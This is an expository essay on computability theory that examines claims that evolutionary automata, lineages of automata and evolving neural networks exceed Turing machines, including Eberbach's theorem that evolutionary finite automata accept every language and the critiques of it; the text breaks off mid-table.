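# Whether evolutionary algorithms with unbounded generations exceed Turing computability, and what follows for self-improving AI

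## Turing machines, evolutionary algorithms and the meanings of "unbounded"

An evolutionary algorithm is a search procedure that keeps a population of candidate solutions, alters them at random, discards the worse ones and repeats. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of what a computer program can do when it has as much time and memory as it needs. On the usual view, an evolutionary algorithm is a program that a Turing machine can run. But a small group of researchers has argued that evolution without a limit on the number of generations computes more than any Turing machine can. If they are right, the classical theorems about what programs cannot do would not apply to an evolving system, and might not apply to AI systems that improve themselves through repeated variation and testing.

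The computer scientist Eugene Eberbach (2024), in *Evolutionary Automata and Deep Evolutionary Computation*, holds that evolution over infinitely many generations can deal with problems that no Turing machine solves. He built the theory with the mathematician Mark Burgin. In a parallel argument about interacting machines, *Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines*, the two men and the computer scientist Peter Wegner deny that Turing machines mark the limit of computation. Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation?*, argue that most such proposals rest on infinite processes that nobody could carry out. The two sides disagree about what counts as computation and what it means to run evolution without a limit.

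Burgin and Eberbach (2013), in *Evolutionary Turing in the Context of Evolutionary Machines*, trace the link between Alan Turing and evolutionary computation to a 1948 report. In it, Turing described networks of simple logic gates with adjustable connections and proposed training them by a kind of genetic search. His superior at the National Physical Laboratory, Sir Charles Darwin, thought the report a "schoolboy essay", and it remained unpublished until 1968.

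### What a Turing machine can and cannot decide

A Turing machine has a tape of squares, each of which holds one symbol; a head that stands on one square at a time; and a finite number of internal states. In the formal definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* sets out, it consists of a finite set of states Q, a finite set of symbols Σ, a starting state and a transition function

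δ : Q × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × Q.

For each state and each symbol under the head, the transition function δ fixes which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. A machine can have as few as two rules: in state q₁ it writes 0, moves right and goes to q₂, and in state q₂ it writes 1, moves right and goes to q₁. Started in q₁ on a blank tape, this machine writes 010101… and never stops. A machine that has to give an answer also needs a halting state.

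Giving Turing machines extra tapes, or letting them choose freely among several next moves, does not enlarge the class of functions they can compute. A machine's rules are a finite text, so they can be written on another machine's tape. Turing used this to construct a universal machine, which reads the description of any Turing machine together with its input and reproduces the run step by step. An ordinary computer is a universal machine except that its memory is limited, so "program" and "Turing machine" are used interchangeably below.

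A function is Turing-computable if a fixed finite program halts with the right answer on every input, however long it takes. A set is decidable if some program always halts and correctly outputs whether a given item belongs to it. A weaker property is to be computably enumerable: a program can list the members, though it may never confirm that something is not a member. (Older texts use "recursive" and "recursively enumerable".)

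The halting problem shows that the two properties differ. The problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program eventually halts on that input. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), Martin Davis first posed it in this form in the early 1950s; Turing's own examples concerned what a machine will print. Suppose that some program H always halts and gives the right answer. Then one can write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p halts on its own text. D loops forever if p halts, and halts if p loops. When D is run on its own text, it must therefore halt exactly when it doesn't halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

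Yet the programs that halt are computably enumerable. A machine can run the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, listing each program that halts. This procedure eventually lists every halting program. No procedure can do the same for the programs that run forever. If one could, a machine could run both procedures, wait for a given program to appear on one of the lists, and so decide the halting problem.

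These are theorems about one formal model. The Church-Turing thesis connects that model with informal calculation by claiming that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by a purely mechanical method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a method as mechanical if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, produces its result in finitely many steps, could in principle be carried out by a human being with paper and pencil, and requires no insight or ingenuity. The thesis links an informal notion to an exact one, and Turing did not think it could be proved mathematically, but the evidence for it is very good. Logicians who started from quite different definitions of calculability arrived at the same class of functions, and Turing derived his machine from a direct analysis of what a human clerk does when calculating.

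The Church-Turing thesis leaves open what every possible machine could compute. Robin Gandy, Turing's doctoral student, distinguished it from the much bolder claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any machine can, which is false if machines may ignore the laws of physics. A mathematical model more powerful than a Turing machine therefore refutes nothing merely by being consistent. Turing himself defined such a model in 1939 by adding an oracle to his machine, a supposed outside source that answers questions no program can answer. All he said about its nature was that it "cannot be a machine".

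Wegner and colleagues accept abstract devices as examples of super-Turing computation, including devices whose steps nobody knows how to implement. Cockshott and Michaelson require that a new system be possible to build and that it at least decide some problem for which Turing machines can only confirm the positive cases. They allow unlimited memory but rule out any calculation that has a completed infinity among its steps. By the looser standard, super-Turing computation has existed as an abstract model since 1939. The stricter standard is the one that matters for a system that anybody might run, so an argument that meets only the looser one does not settle anything about such systems.

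### The evolutionary loop

Eberbach writes the generic evolutionary algorithm as a recurrence:

X[t+1] = s(v(X[t])).

X[t] is the population in generation t. The variation operator v produces altered individuals by randomly changing one individual (mutation) or recombining two (crossover). The selection operator s picks the next generation using a fitness function f, which assigns each individual a number. The definition also includes an initial population X[0] and a stopping condition. The main branches of the field differ mostly in what they evolve. Genetic algorithms work on bit strings, evolution strategies on lists of real numbers, genetic programming on tree-shaped programs, and evolutionary programming on finite-state machines.

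A population of two four-bit strings can illustrate the loop. Let the fitness of a string be the number of 1s in it. Let v keep both strings and add a copy of each with one randomly chosen bit flipped, and let s keep the two fittest of the resulting four. In the run below, the flipped bits are the fourth bit of 0110 and the first bit of 1000 in the first generation, then the first bit of 0111 and the second bit of 0110 in the second.

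| Stage | Strings (fitness) |
|---|---|
| X[0] | 0110 (2), 1000 (1) |
| v(X[0]) | 0110 (2), 1000 (1), 0111 (3), 0000 (0) |
| X[1] = s(v(X[0])) | 0111 (3), 0110 (2) |
| v(X[1]) | 0111 (3), 0110 (2), 1111 (4), 0010 (1) |
| X[2] = s(v(X[1])) | 1111 (4), 0111 (3) |

Two generations were enough because the draws were lucky. A string with three 1s has one chance in four of becoming 1111 in each generation, so the probability that ten further generations all fail is up to (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6 per cent. More generations bring this probability closer to zero but never to zero, so even for this toy problem, no number of generations fixed in advance guarantees success.

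In this example, 1111 is clearly the best possible string. In practical applications, it is often impossible to verify that the best individual so far is optimal, so practitioners stop after a set number of generations or when progress stalls. Eberbach thinks this cut-off needlessly limits the algorithms' power and proposes removing it.

### Three ways to remove the limit

The gain from removing the cut-off depends on what replaces it. Consider a loop designed to determine whether some program p halts. Its population is a single provisional answer, which starts as "no". In generation t, variation adds "yes" as an alternative to the current answer, and selection runs p for t steps, keeping "yes" if p has halted by then and "no" otherwise. This is a very simple form of evolution, but it fits the recurrence, and one fixed program can run it by storing the generation number on an unused part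 of the tape.

Suppose the loop stops as soon as the answer is "yes". Every successful run then takes finitely many generations, even though no limit was set in advance. Burgin and Eberbach call this the terminal or finite mode, and distinguish it from a bounded mode, in which a single number N caps the generations of every run. The two modes differ in the order of their quantifiers, since in the terminal mode each run has its own N, and these can grow without limit.

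The definition of a Turing-computable function already puts no limit on running time. A Turing machine can hold X[t] on its tape, compute v and then s, test the stopping condition and repeat. If the loop stops, whether after ten generations or 10¹⁰⁰, the machine stops with the same result. So long as one program describes every step, removing the limit in this sense adds no computing power. The loop for p, for example, confirms every program that halts and runs forever without an answer for every program that doesn't. The halting programs are therefore computably enumerable, as they already are with ordinary Turing machines.

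Eberbach defends the appeal to infinity on the grounds that Turing machines have an infinite tape. But a machine that halts has taken finitely many steps, so it has visited only finitely many squares. For this reason Cockshott and Michaelson call the tape "unbounded, rather than infinite". Nobody can tell in general how much tape a calculation will need, but one can always add another square when the last is full. Their reply seems right, and it means that the tape is no precedent for appealing to infinity. The tape does need room to grow, which Turing's gate networks of 1948 lacked. Turing believed that these networks could simulate his universal machine, but Burgin and Eberbach note that a network with a fixed number of gates cannot.

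If the loop runs without a stopping condition, we can take as its result whichever answer eventually stops changing. The answer starts as "no" and switches to "yes" if and when p halts, so the final answer is correct for every p. No halting program can achieve this. But an observer who sees "no" cannot tell from it whether the answer is final, because a program that will halt next year looks the same today as one that never will. Such answers are limit-computable, meaning that a program reaches them after finitely many revisions, without signalling that it has stopped revising. Burgin and Eberbach's inductive mode defines results this way, and their limit mode also allows populations that only approach a limit.

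The remaining possibility is to complete the infinite run and then read the answer. Philosophers have described an accelerating Turing machine that would do this. It performs its first operation in one moment, the second in half a moment, the third in a quarter, and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, it has performed infinitely many operations after two moments. The machine writes 0 on a chosen square, simulates p, and replaces the 0 with 1 if p halts. After two moments, the square holds the solution to the halting problem for p. Cockshott and Michaelson object that the parts of a computer must exchange signals, which travel no faster than light. If the first step takes a microsecond, light travels about 300 metres during that step. After twenty halvings, it travels only 0.3 millimetres per step, and after forty, roughly the width of an atom.

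Eberbach compares processes that converge after infinitely many steps to a convergent series, which has infinitely many terms but can be summed in finite time with a formula. The comparison holds only where such a formula exists. A general method for computing the outcome of running any program p forever would decide the halting problem, which no program can do. And if infinite runs could be completed, any program could benefit from them, whether or not it was evolutionary, so the gain would not be due to evolution in particular.

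Eberbach writes of "an infinite (unbounded) number of generations", as if the two adjectives were synonyms. His main theorem, however, uses the terminal mode, in which acceptance comes after finitely many generations, and there a single program gains nothing from the missing limit. If evolution does have more power than a Turing machine, the source must lie in something besides the number of generations. He attributes super-Turing power in general to interaction, evolution and infinity. Applied to evolutionary algorithms, these headings break up into five candidates:

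1. An infinite sequence of different machines. In the evolutionary automata of Burgin and Eberbach each generation may have a machine of its own, and no single program need generate the sequence.
2. Answers reached only in the limit, which may be correct where no halting program is.
3. Random mutation, since no program generates the outcomes of genuine coin tosses.
4. Feedback from an environment, which might supply information or assign fitness in a way that no program can reproduce.
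5. Self-modification, in which the algorithm rewrites its own operators v and s and perhaps turns into something more powerful than the program it started as.

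## The theorem that evolving automata accept every language

The claim that evolution computes more than any Turing machine is over twenty years old, and the argument for it has changed. Eberbach introduced the evolutionary Turing machine, a sequence of Turing machines in which each passes a population to the next, in a conference paper of 2002 and an article of 2005. Eberbach later wrote that those papers indicated that evolutionary computation might be non-algorithmic and might even solve the halting problem. Wegner and Eberbach (2004), in *New Models of Computation*, named evolution, the Internet and robotics as things that Turing machines are too weak to describe. Cockshott and Michaelson, who rejected the argument, summarise it as the claim that evolution changes both the solutions and the algorithms in each generation, and that a random search may take infinitely many steps even with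 finitely many candidates. But a Turing machine can also run forever, so the risk of an endless search is no sign of extra power.

Burgin and Eberbach made the argument more definite in their 2006 paper *Evolutionary Optimization in an Algorithmic Setting*. They argued that an infinite sequence of Turing machines may work like a limit Turing machine, whose result is the limit of the words it writes, and that such a machine is more powerful than an ordinary one. This version depends on answers reached only in the limit.

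The version of the theorem that Eberbach now defends does not use limits. In *Modeling Evolution by Evolutionary Machines*, Burgin and Eberbach (2016) credit it to a paper they published in 2007, while Wegner and colleagues credit a later article by Burgin and Eberbach in the *Computer Journal*. Burgin and Eberbach (2009) asked which classes of evolutionary automata contain a universal member, and in 2012 Wegner joined them in proving a similar theorem about interacting machines. Eberbach centred his 2024 paper on the theorem about evolutionary automata and kept it in an August 2025 revision. The revision adds a caution that evolutionary algorithms do not in general reach every point in their search space, which matters for finding optima but does not affect the theorem.

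### Evolutionary automata and their modes

In this theorem, a language is any set of words, where a word is a finite string of symbols from some finite alphabet Σ. A yes-or-no problem becomes a language when its instances are written as words. For example, the halting problem becomes the set of texts of all programs that halt, and solving it means determining which words belong to that set.

A finite automaton is the simplest machine that accepts languages. It reads a word once from left to right, updates its state at each symbol, and accepts the word if it ends in an accepting state. It has finitely many states and no tape to write on, so its current state is its only record of what it has read. Eberbach uses a variant that also outputs a word as it reads, so that one automaton can pass a word to another.

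Now let K be any class of machines, such as all finite automata or all Turing machines. A basic evolutionary K-automaton is a finite or infinite sequence

E = {E[0], E[1], E[2], …}

of machines from K. The level automaton E[t] receives the population X[t], applies variation and selection to it, and outputs X[t+1], which goes to E[t+1]. In the ordinary evolutionary loop, the same operators v and s serve every generation. Here each generation may have its own:

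X[t+1] = s[t](v[t](X[t])).

An evolutionary automaton is called an evolutionary finite automaton if all its level automata are finite automata, and an evolutionary Turing machine if they are all Turing machines. Burgin and Eberbach also define general evolutionary automata, which can send a population back to the previous level as well as on to the next. They prove that this ability adds no computational power when the level automata are Turing machines.

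The same sequence can give different results depending on the mode, the convention for reading off an answer. The main modes are these:

| Mode | What counts as a result |
|---|---|
| Bounded | A result within N generations, with the same N for every input |
| Terminal | Acceptance by some level automaton after finitely many generations, however many the input needs |
| Recursive | The population on which the automaton halts because it meets the search condition |
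| Inductive | The population that eventually stops changing, whether or not the automaton halts |
| Limit | The limit that the populations approach |
| Infinite | Acceptance by infinitely many level automata |

In their papers of 2013 and 2016, Burgin and Eberbach use "recursive mode" somewhat differently, for runs that may go back to earlier levels.

None of this specifies how E[t+1] is obtained from E[t]. The 2006 definition required that only generation 0 be given in advance, that each later population depend only on the one before it, and that v and s be computable. Eberbach says he deliberately left the evolution of the level automata open so that practitioners can experiment. He compares this with the definition of a Turing machine, which doesn't prescribe a particular transition function either. But a Turing machine's transition function must be a finite table fixed before the run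 begins, and the definition of an evolutionary automaton includes no such requirement for the sequence as a whole.

### A sequence that accepts aⁿbⁿ

The language aⁿbⁿ consists of every word with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, including the empty word, ab and aabb. No single finite automaton accepts exactly these words. Suppose one with k states did. Among the k + 1 strings of 0 to k a's, two different strings, aⁱ and aʲ, must leave it in the same state, because it has only k states. From that state it must treat any continuation alike. Since it accepts aⁱbⁱ, it also accepts aʲbⁱ, which is not in the language because i ≠ j.

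An evolutionary finite automaton gets around this by using a different automaton for each length. E[0] accepts only the empty word, E[1] only ab, E[2] only aabb, and in general E[t] accepts only aᵗbᵗ. Each passes every other word on unchanged. The initial population X[0] is the single word to be tested. If that word is aabb, E[0] and E[1] pass it on and E[2] accepts it. If it is aab, every automaton passes it on. In terminal mode, the sequence therefore accepts exactly the words aⁿbⁿ.

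Each level automaton is finite, but the number of states grows with each generation. E[t] needs 2t + 2 states: one for each stage of reading aᵗbᵗ correctly, from no symbols to all 2t, and one for any input that departs from aᵗbᵗ. At generation 1,000, the automaton has 2,002 states. The argument about k states does not apply to the whole sequence because the number of states has no upper bound.

Eberbach gives the same construction for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which even a finite automaton with a stack cannot accept. A Turing machine can accept both languages by counting the letters. These examples therefore show that the sequence can do more than a single finite automaton, but not that it can do more than a Turing machine.

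### The proof for every language

Eberbach's Theorem 5.3 removes the restriction to simple patterns. In terminal mode, evolutionary finite automata accept every language over Σ, including those that no Turing machine accepts.

The proof takes an arbitrary language L. Its words can be arranged in a list w₀, w₁, w₂, … , for instance by length and then alphabetically. For each word w there is a finite automaton A_w that accepts w and passes every other word on unchanged. Let E[t] be the automaton for w_t. If a word u belongs to L, it stands somewhere in the list, say at place t. The earlier level automata pass it on and E[t] accepts it, after t + 1 generations. If u does not belong to L, no level automaton accepts it. So E accepts exactly the words of L. (If L is finite, the sequence can end after the last word, and if L is empty, a single automaton that accepts nothing will do.)

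The proof is correct. Let L be the set of texts of all programs that run forever. This set is not computably enumerable, so no Turing machine accepts exactly its members. Yet a sequence of finite automata does, accepting each such program after finitely many generations. As Wegner and colleagues point out for their interacting machines, no component uses an oracle or a more powerful system. Each one only compares its input with a single stored word. More powerful automata at each level would add nothing, since evolutionary finite automata already accept every language.

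The theorem as stated covers only acceptance, so a word outside L passes from level to level without ever getting a "no". Wegner and colleagues nevertheless write that their machines can decide arbitrary sets of words. Their claim holds if the construction is changed slightly, so that u₀, u₁, u₂, … lists all the words over Σ, whether or not they belong to L, and E[t] recognises u_t and answers "yes" if it is in L and "no" if it isn't. Every word then gets the right answer after finitely many generations. If L is the set of halting programs, this sequence decides the halting problem.

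Eberbach explains this power by counting. A program is a finite text, so all programs can be put in a numbered list. No such list can contain every language, because for any list L₀, L₁, L₂, … we can form a new language that contains the word u₀ exactly when L₀ does not, u₁ exactly when L₁ does not, and so on, and this language differs from every one in the list. There are therefore more languages than programs, and most languages have no program that accepts them. An evolutionary finite automaton, however, is in general an infinite sequence, and there are enough infinite sequences to assign a different one to every language.

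Eberbach acknowledges that we cannot construct the sequence for an undecidable language, so we would not know that a particular automaton was the right one. Wegner and colleagues likewise call their proof "not effectively constructive but existential", meaning that it shows a suitable sequence exists but not how to obtain it. They write that applying the proof to a language that is not computably enumerable would first require knowing all its words, which in their example means solving the halting problem.

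### Whether ordinary genetic algorithms are finite automata

To connect the theorem with evolutionary computation as people practise it, Eberbach argues that the standard algorithms are already evolutionary finite automata. Genetic algorithms, genetic programming, evolution strategies and evolutionary programming all run in a simple loop, which he writes as a regular expression:

initialise (vary, evaluate, select, goal not met)* goal met.

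The star means "repeat any number of times". Finite automata accept exactly the languages that regular expressions describe, so he concludes that the algorithms are finite automata, however complex their fitness functions and operators are.

The conclusion does not follow. A Turing machine also runs in a loop:

start (carry out one step, not yet halted)* halted.

By the same reasoning, every Turing machine would be a finite automaton. The expression describes the order of the operations but leaves out how hard each one is and the data they work on, which for a Turing machine is the tape.

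Repeating even a very simple operation can exceed what a finite automaton can do. Suppose one finite automaton reads a word of a's followed by b's, crosses out the leftmost remaining a and the leftmost remaining b, and passes on the result. It accepts if it finds exactly one a and one b left, or if the word is empty at the start. In the example below, crossed-out letters appear as x and y.

| Generation | Word received | Outcome |
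|---|---|---|
| 0 | aaabbb | passes on xaaybb |
| 1 | xaaybb | passes on xxayyb |
| 2 | xxayyb | accepts |

If the numbers of a's and b's differ, one letter is reduced to a single copy while the other still has at least two, so the automaton never finds exactly one of each. Copies of this automaton, one per generation, therefore accept exactly the words aⁿbⁿ. No single finite automaton can do this, but the copies can because the word itself serves as their memory.

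This also affects Burgin and Eberbach's theorem that a basic evolutionary finite automaton whose sequence repeats periodically accepts only languages that a single finite automaton could accept. Their proof treats the repeated copies as one machine. That is correct if the copies pass words on unchanged, but the definition lets them alter the population, in which case the crossing-out automaton is a counterexample.

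The operations inside an evolutionary loop may be demanding, and the loop's structure puts no limit on their difficulty. In genetic programming, for example, the individuals are programs. Burgin and Eberbach pointed out in 2006 that if a program's fitness is the time it takes to reach its goal, computing that fitness may require running or simulating the program.

Some genetic algorithms are finite-state systems because the size of their population and individuals is fixed. A population of 100 strings of 100 bits each has at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰¹⁰. If the operators are fixed and keep no other record, the algorithm moves at random among these states. Any computer with limited memory is finite-state in the same sense. The number of states is no longer finite if individuals can grow without limit, as evolved programs may.

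Even if the argument worked, it would not give ordinary evolutionary algorithms the power of the theorem. Eberbach describes their level automata as fixed, except in evolution strategies, which adjust how widely they mutate as they run. The theorem requires a sequence of automata chosen to fit the language, with a new word in each generation. An ordinary genetic algorithm left running forever would repeat the same program, so it would not produce such a sequence.

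### Interaction, evolution and infinity

Eberbach places the theorem in a wider account of super-Turing computation, which he developed in earlier papers with Wegner and the computer scientist Dina Goldin. It traces all extra power to three principles:

- **Interaction:** the model is open, and its agent deals with a more powerful component or with infinitely many components.
- **Evolution:** the model can turn into a more powerful one by means of variation operators that no program computes.
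- **Infinity:** the model may use unbounded time, memory or numbers of computing elements, an unbounded initial configuration, or an infinite alphabet.

As stated, two of these principles can assume the power they are meant to explain. An agent that consults a more powerful component gains power only because the component already has it, and an operator that no program computes is beyond Turing machines from the outset. The evolutionary Turing machine of 2006 would not qualify under the evolution principle, because its v and s are computable. The infinity principle groups together things with very different effects. Turing machines already have unbounded time and memory, but an infinite initial configuration could hold the answer to every instance of the halting problem before the computation starts.

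Eberbach's own comparison of models suggests that infinitely many steps are not enough to accept every language. He conjectures that cellular automata, which are grids of simple machines that update in step with their neighbours, have the full power of evolutionary automata if each cell may contain a different machine. He leaves open whether accelerating Turing machines and others that complete infinitely many steps also have this power. The counting argument shows that they do not, because each still has a finite program, and there are too few finite programs to cover every language. These machines can solve the halting problem in the abstract, but evolutionary automata with freely chosen sequences can accept every language.

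He gives several reasons for still studying infinite models. He says a proof that a problem is undecidable should be the beginning of work on it, since one may still decide special cases, perhaps nearly all of them, or approximate the answer. This is good advice, but ordinary programs can do both, because undecidability rules out only a single program that is right on every input.

Another reason is an analogy with neural networks. In theory, three layers are enough to represent any mapping from real numbers to real numbers, but networks with many more layers work better in many applications. Eberbach hopes that additional generations will help evolution similarly, so he calls his proposal "deep evolutionary computation". He adds that infinitely many layers would let a neural network solve undecidable problems too. The practical success of deep networks does not support this last claim, because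 those networks have finitely many layers and depth improved their performance on computable tasks.

His most general defence is that mathematics uses infinity everywhere, from infinite series and integrals to probability theory, and that the Sun's limited lifespan is no reason for it to stop. He accepts that real applications can only approximate an infinite process, and describes his paper as showing what evolution could express rather than how to achieve it in practice. He only hypothesises that evolution in nature may be as powerful as his automata, and grants that nobody can prove this without a formal definition of natural evolution. This is a reasonable defence of studying infinite objects, and few mathematicians would object to it.

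The comparison with a Turing machine's tape fits this theorem better than it fits the completion of an infinite run, for which the tape is a poor precedent. Accepting a word at E[t] uses only t + 1 level automata, so these, like squares of tape, can be added as they are needed. But a new square of tape is blank, and adding it requires no knowledge of the problem. The next level automaton has to recognise a particular word of the language, so whoever adds it must know which word that is.

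## Sequences of machines that no program generates

The theorem that evolutionary finite automata accept every language puts no condition on how the next level automaton is chosen. If a program chooses it, they accept only languages that Turing machines can accept. Call a sequence E[0], E[1], E[2], … computable if some program G, given any t, halts and outputs a description of E[t]. The terminal languages of computable sequences are exactly the computably enumerable languages, whether the level automata are finite automata or Turing machines.

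### The proof in both directions

Take a computable sequence and a word w. A single program can follow the word through the generations:

1. Set X[0] = w and t = 0.
2. Run G on t to obtain E[t].
3. Run E[t] on X[t]. If it accepts, halt and accept w.
4. Otherwise take its output as X[t+1], add 1 to t and return to step 2.

This program accepts w exactly when some level automaton does. If E[t] is a Turing machine, it may run forever at step 3, but then the evolutionary automaton never reaches the next generation either, so both still accept the same words. Another program can list the whole language by running this one on more and more words for more and more steps, just as a machine can list the halting programs. The terminal language is therefore computably enumerable.

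For the converse, let L be any computably enumerable language and let P be a program that lists its words. To produce E[t], G runs P for t steps. If P prints a word w at step t, then E[t] is the automaton that accepts w and passes every other word on. Otherwise, E[t] passes every word on. G always halts, because it runs P for only t steps. Some level automaton accepts a word exactly when P prints that word, so the terminal language is L.

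The set of halting programs shows how this works. Number all programs p₀, p₁, p₂, … and let each generation test whether one program halts after exactly so many steps. If it does, the level automaton accepts the text of that program. Suppose that p₀ halts after two steps, p₁ runs forever and p₂ halts after one step. The sequence then begins like this:

| Generation | Program tested | Steps | Level automaton |
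|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p₀ | 1 | passes every word on |
| 1 | p₀ | 2 | accepts the text of p₀ |
| 2 | p₁ | 1 | passes every word on |
| 3 | p₀ | 3 | passes every word on |
| 4 | p₁ | 2 | passes every word on |
| 5 | p₂ | 1 | accepts the text of p₂ |

The sequence eventually tries every combination of program and number of steps, so it accepts every halting program. The text of p₁ passes from level to level forever. A short program can generate the sequence even though the language is undecidable, because terminal mode never requires it to answer "no". If the sequence had to answer "yes" or "no" to every word after finitely many generations, the simulation above would turn it into a program that decides the language. So no program can generate a sequence of automata that decides the halting problem, although the previous section showed that such a sequence exists.

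This result corrects Eberbach's concession that we cannot construct the sequence for an undecidable language. One of his two examples is the language of the universal Turing machine, which consists of all pairs of a program and an input that the program accepts. That language is computably enumerable, so the construction above produces its sequence. His other example is the diagonalization language, which consists of the programs that do not accept their own text. It is not computably enumerable, so the theorem rules out any program that finds all of its words and nothing else, though a program can find some of them, even infinitely many. Eberbach therefore concedes too little when his conclusion describes the task of finding the words of such languages as "not done yet".

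### More sequences than programs

Eberbach's counting argument about languages also applies directly to sequences of automata. Let u₀, u₁, u₂, … be all the words over the alphabet, and take any infinite sequence of bits b₀b₁b₂…. Let E[t] accept u_t if b_t is 1, and let it pass every word on if b_t is 0. The terminal language then contains exactly the words whose bit is 1, so the bit sequence already specifies the language, and each automaton only encodes one bit.

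Like languages, bit sequences are uncountable, meaning that no numbered list can contain them all. Only countably many are computable, because each computable sequence has a program and programs can be numbered.

As Eberbach says, this is why evolutionary automata are more expressive than Turing machines, but the comparison is between infinite objects and finite ones. Turing machines would also accept every language if their tapes could start with all the bits b₀b₁b₂… already on them.

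### What the definitions allow

Burgin and Eberbach's 2006 definition restricted the sequence more tightly, with computable operators and only generation 0 given in advance. In their description of a universal evolutionary Turing machine, each generation yields a pair (TM[t+1], X[t+1]), the next machine and the next population. One program can therefore start from TM[0] and X[0] and compute every later pair in turn, so the sequence is computable, and in terminal mode it accepts only computably enumerable languages. In a remark after the definition, they say they will later lift the restriction "to allow nonrecursive solutions", where "nonrecursive" is the older word for uncomputable.

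The computability requirement has to apply to the sequence as a whole, not just to each generation's operators. Every finite automaton is computable, including each one in the sequence for the diagonalization language, but no program can produce those automata in the right order.

Eberbach's 2024 definition has no such restriction and deliberately leaves open how the automata evolve. He suggests that practitioners could mutate the automata and learn by trial and error, or use background knowledge "if we know which string should be accepted in the next generation". If they write the trial and error as a program without genuine coin tosses, the sequence of automata is computable and they gain nothing. The background knowledge is knowledge of the language itself, which the automaton was supposed to provide.

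Eberbach also lists "recursively generated" evolutionary Turing machines as one of the classes that can be studied, and Eberbach and Burgin (2013) wrote a chapter about them, *Recursively Generated Evolutionary Turing Machines and Evolutionary Automata*. But Eberbach's theorem about all languages concerns the unrestricted class.

### Advice and the class P/poly

Complexity theorists' standard model of uncomputable help is the Turing machine with advice. Besides its input, the machine receives a text α(n) that depends only on the input's length n, and the function α need not be computable. If α(n) can be any length, it can contain the answers for all 2ⁿ binary words of length n, so every language is decidable with the right advice.

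A language belongs to the class P/poly if some machine with advice decides it with both the number of steps and the length of the advice growing no faster than a fixed power of n. These limits still admit undecidable languages. *The Super-Turing Computational Power of Plastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cabessa and Siegelmann, 2014) gives a standard example. All pairs of a program and an input are numbered, and the language consists of the words 1ⁿ, a row of n ones, for which the program in pair n halts on its input. There is only one candidate word of each length, so one bit of advice per length is enough. The machine checks that its input consists only of ones and then outputs the bit, which takes about n steps. No ordinary program decides this language, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

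The advice in this example is the answer itself, but advice can also be much shorter than a list of answers. Suppose we want to know which programs of exactly 20 bits halt when run on their own text. There are 1,048,576 texts of that length, so a full list of answers would need as many bits. But we only need to know how many of the programs halt, and that number fits into 21 bits. A machine given this number can run all the programs in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest never will. The wait may be enormous, so this method does not put the problem in P/poly. A small uncomputable item can therefore settle many questions, though someone still has to supply it.

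Most languages remain outside P/poly. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible sets of answers for the binary words of length n, but n³ bits of advice, for example, can pick out only 2 to the power n³ of them, a tiny fraction when n is large.

### Lineages of automata

The computer scientists Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann arrived at sequences of finite automata independently of Eberbach's theorem and described the source of the sequences' power more exactly. According to *Deterministic Autopoietic Automata* (Furer, 2009), they defined evolving interactive systems in 2001 to model endless computation on a machine that keeps changing, for instance through new hardware or software.

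Verbaan, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2004) developed the theory of lineages in *Lineages of Automata*. A lineage is a sequence of finite automata that read an endless stream of symbols and write another. Only one automaton is active at a time. When it enters one of its exit states, the next automaton starts in that same state and continues from the next symbol. The stream never restarts from the beginning, as a word does in an evolutionary automaton, so the shared state is the only information one automaton passes to the next. The definition allows sequences that no program can generate.

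Their proof that lineages exceed Turing machines uses a set N of positive integers that is not computably enumerable. Let n₁, n₂, n₃, … be the members of N in some order. One lineage writes n₁ ones and a zero, then n₂ ones and a zero, and so on, whatever its input. Its automata can do this because their states already contain the members of N. No Turing machine can produce this output, because doing so would enumerate N.

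Verbaan and colleagues also showed that a lineage can carry out a translation defined for every input stream exactly when each output symbol depends only on the input received so far. The translation need not be computable. They also showed that, for an alphabet of c symbols, the automaton at place n never needs more than cⁿ states. At that size, the lineage is an endlessly growing look-up table in which the automaton at place n has a separate state for every possible history of n symbols, with the correct response attached.

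Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2002), in *The Emergent Computational Potential of Evolving Artificial Living Systems*, state that such sequences are equivalent in computational power to interactive Turing machines with advice. These machines read a stream of input and, at time t, may consult the advice for any number up to t. They can simulate a sequence of automata because the advice can describe each next automaton. Conversely, a sequence of automata can simulate such a machine. By time t, the machine can have consulted only a finite amount of advice and can be in only finitely many configurations, so a large enough finite automaton can have all of them built in.

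They conclude from the equivalence that no Turing machine without advice could simulate human society, because society develops in an unpredictable, non-algorithmic way. But being unpredictable doesn't make something uncomputable, since a program can be so complicated that nobody can foresee its output, even though that output is computable. They are more careful about undecidable problems. They say that a community of their automata would need outside inputs carrying the same information as the advice, that no algorithm can obtain these inputs, and that the right ones for a problem such as the halting problem are unavailable in practice.

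Wiedermann's later paper *Autopoietic Automata* (2005) examines what happens when the automata produce their own successors. Each automaton can read its own program and write a modified program for its offspring. Such a lineage has exactly the power of a nondeterministic interactive Turing machine, which may choose among several moves but receives no advice. To simulate the lineage, the machine keeps the current automaton's program on one tape and writes the offspring's program on another. When the automaton reproduces, the two tapes switch roles. This is the argument from the start of this section, applied to endless streams. Yet one of these automata can, given suitable inputs, start a lineage that includes every automaton of this type, so their complexity can grow without limit even though the lineage receives no advice. Furer showed that all these results also hold without nondeterminism.

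### Neural networks with evolving weights

Jérémie Cabessa and Hava Siegelmann make a similar claim about neural networks. In a recurrent network, the outputs of the neurons feed back into the network, so it can compute over time. They calculate the activity of neuron i at time t + 1 as

x_i(t+1) = σ( Σ_j a_ij(t) x_j(t) + Σ_j b_ij(t) u_j(t) + c_i(t) ).

Here x_j(t) is the activity of neuron j and u_j(t) is an input. The weights a, b and c set the strength of each influence, and σ replaces values below 0 by 0 and values above 1 by 1. In an ordinary network of this type the weights are constant. In Cabessa and Siegelmann, in *Evolving Recurrent Neural Networks are Super-Turing*, and in their 2014 paper, the weights may change at every step. The power of a network depends on its weights as follows, where the last two rows refer to networks that answer in polynomial time:

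| Network | Equivalent machine | Uncomputable item needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that are only on or off | finite automaton | none |
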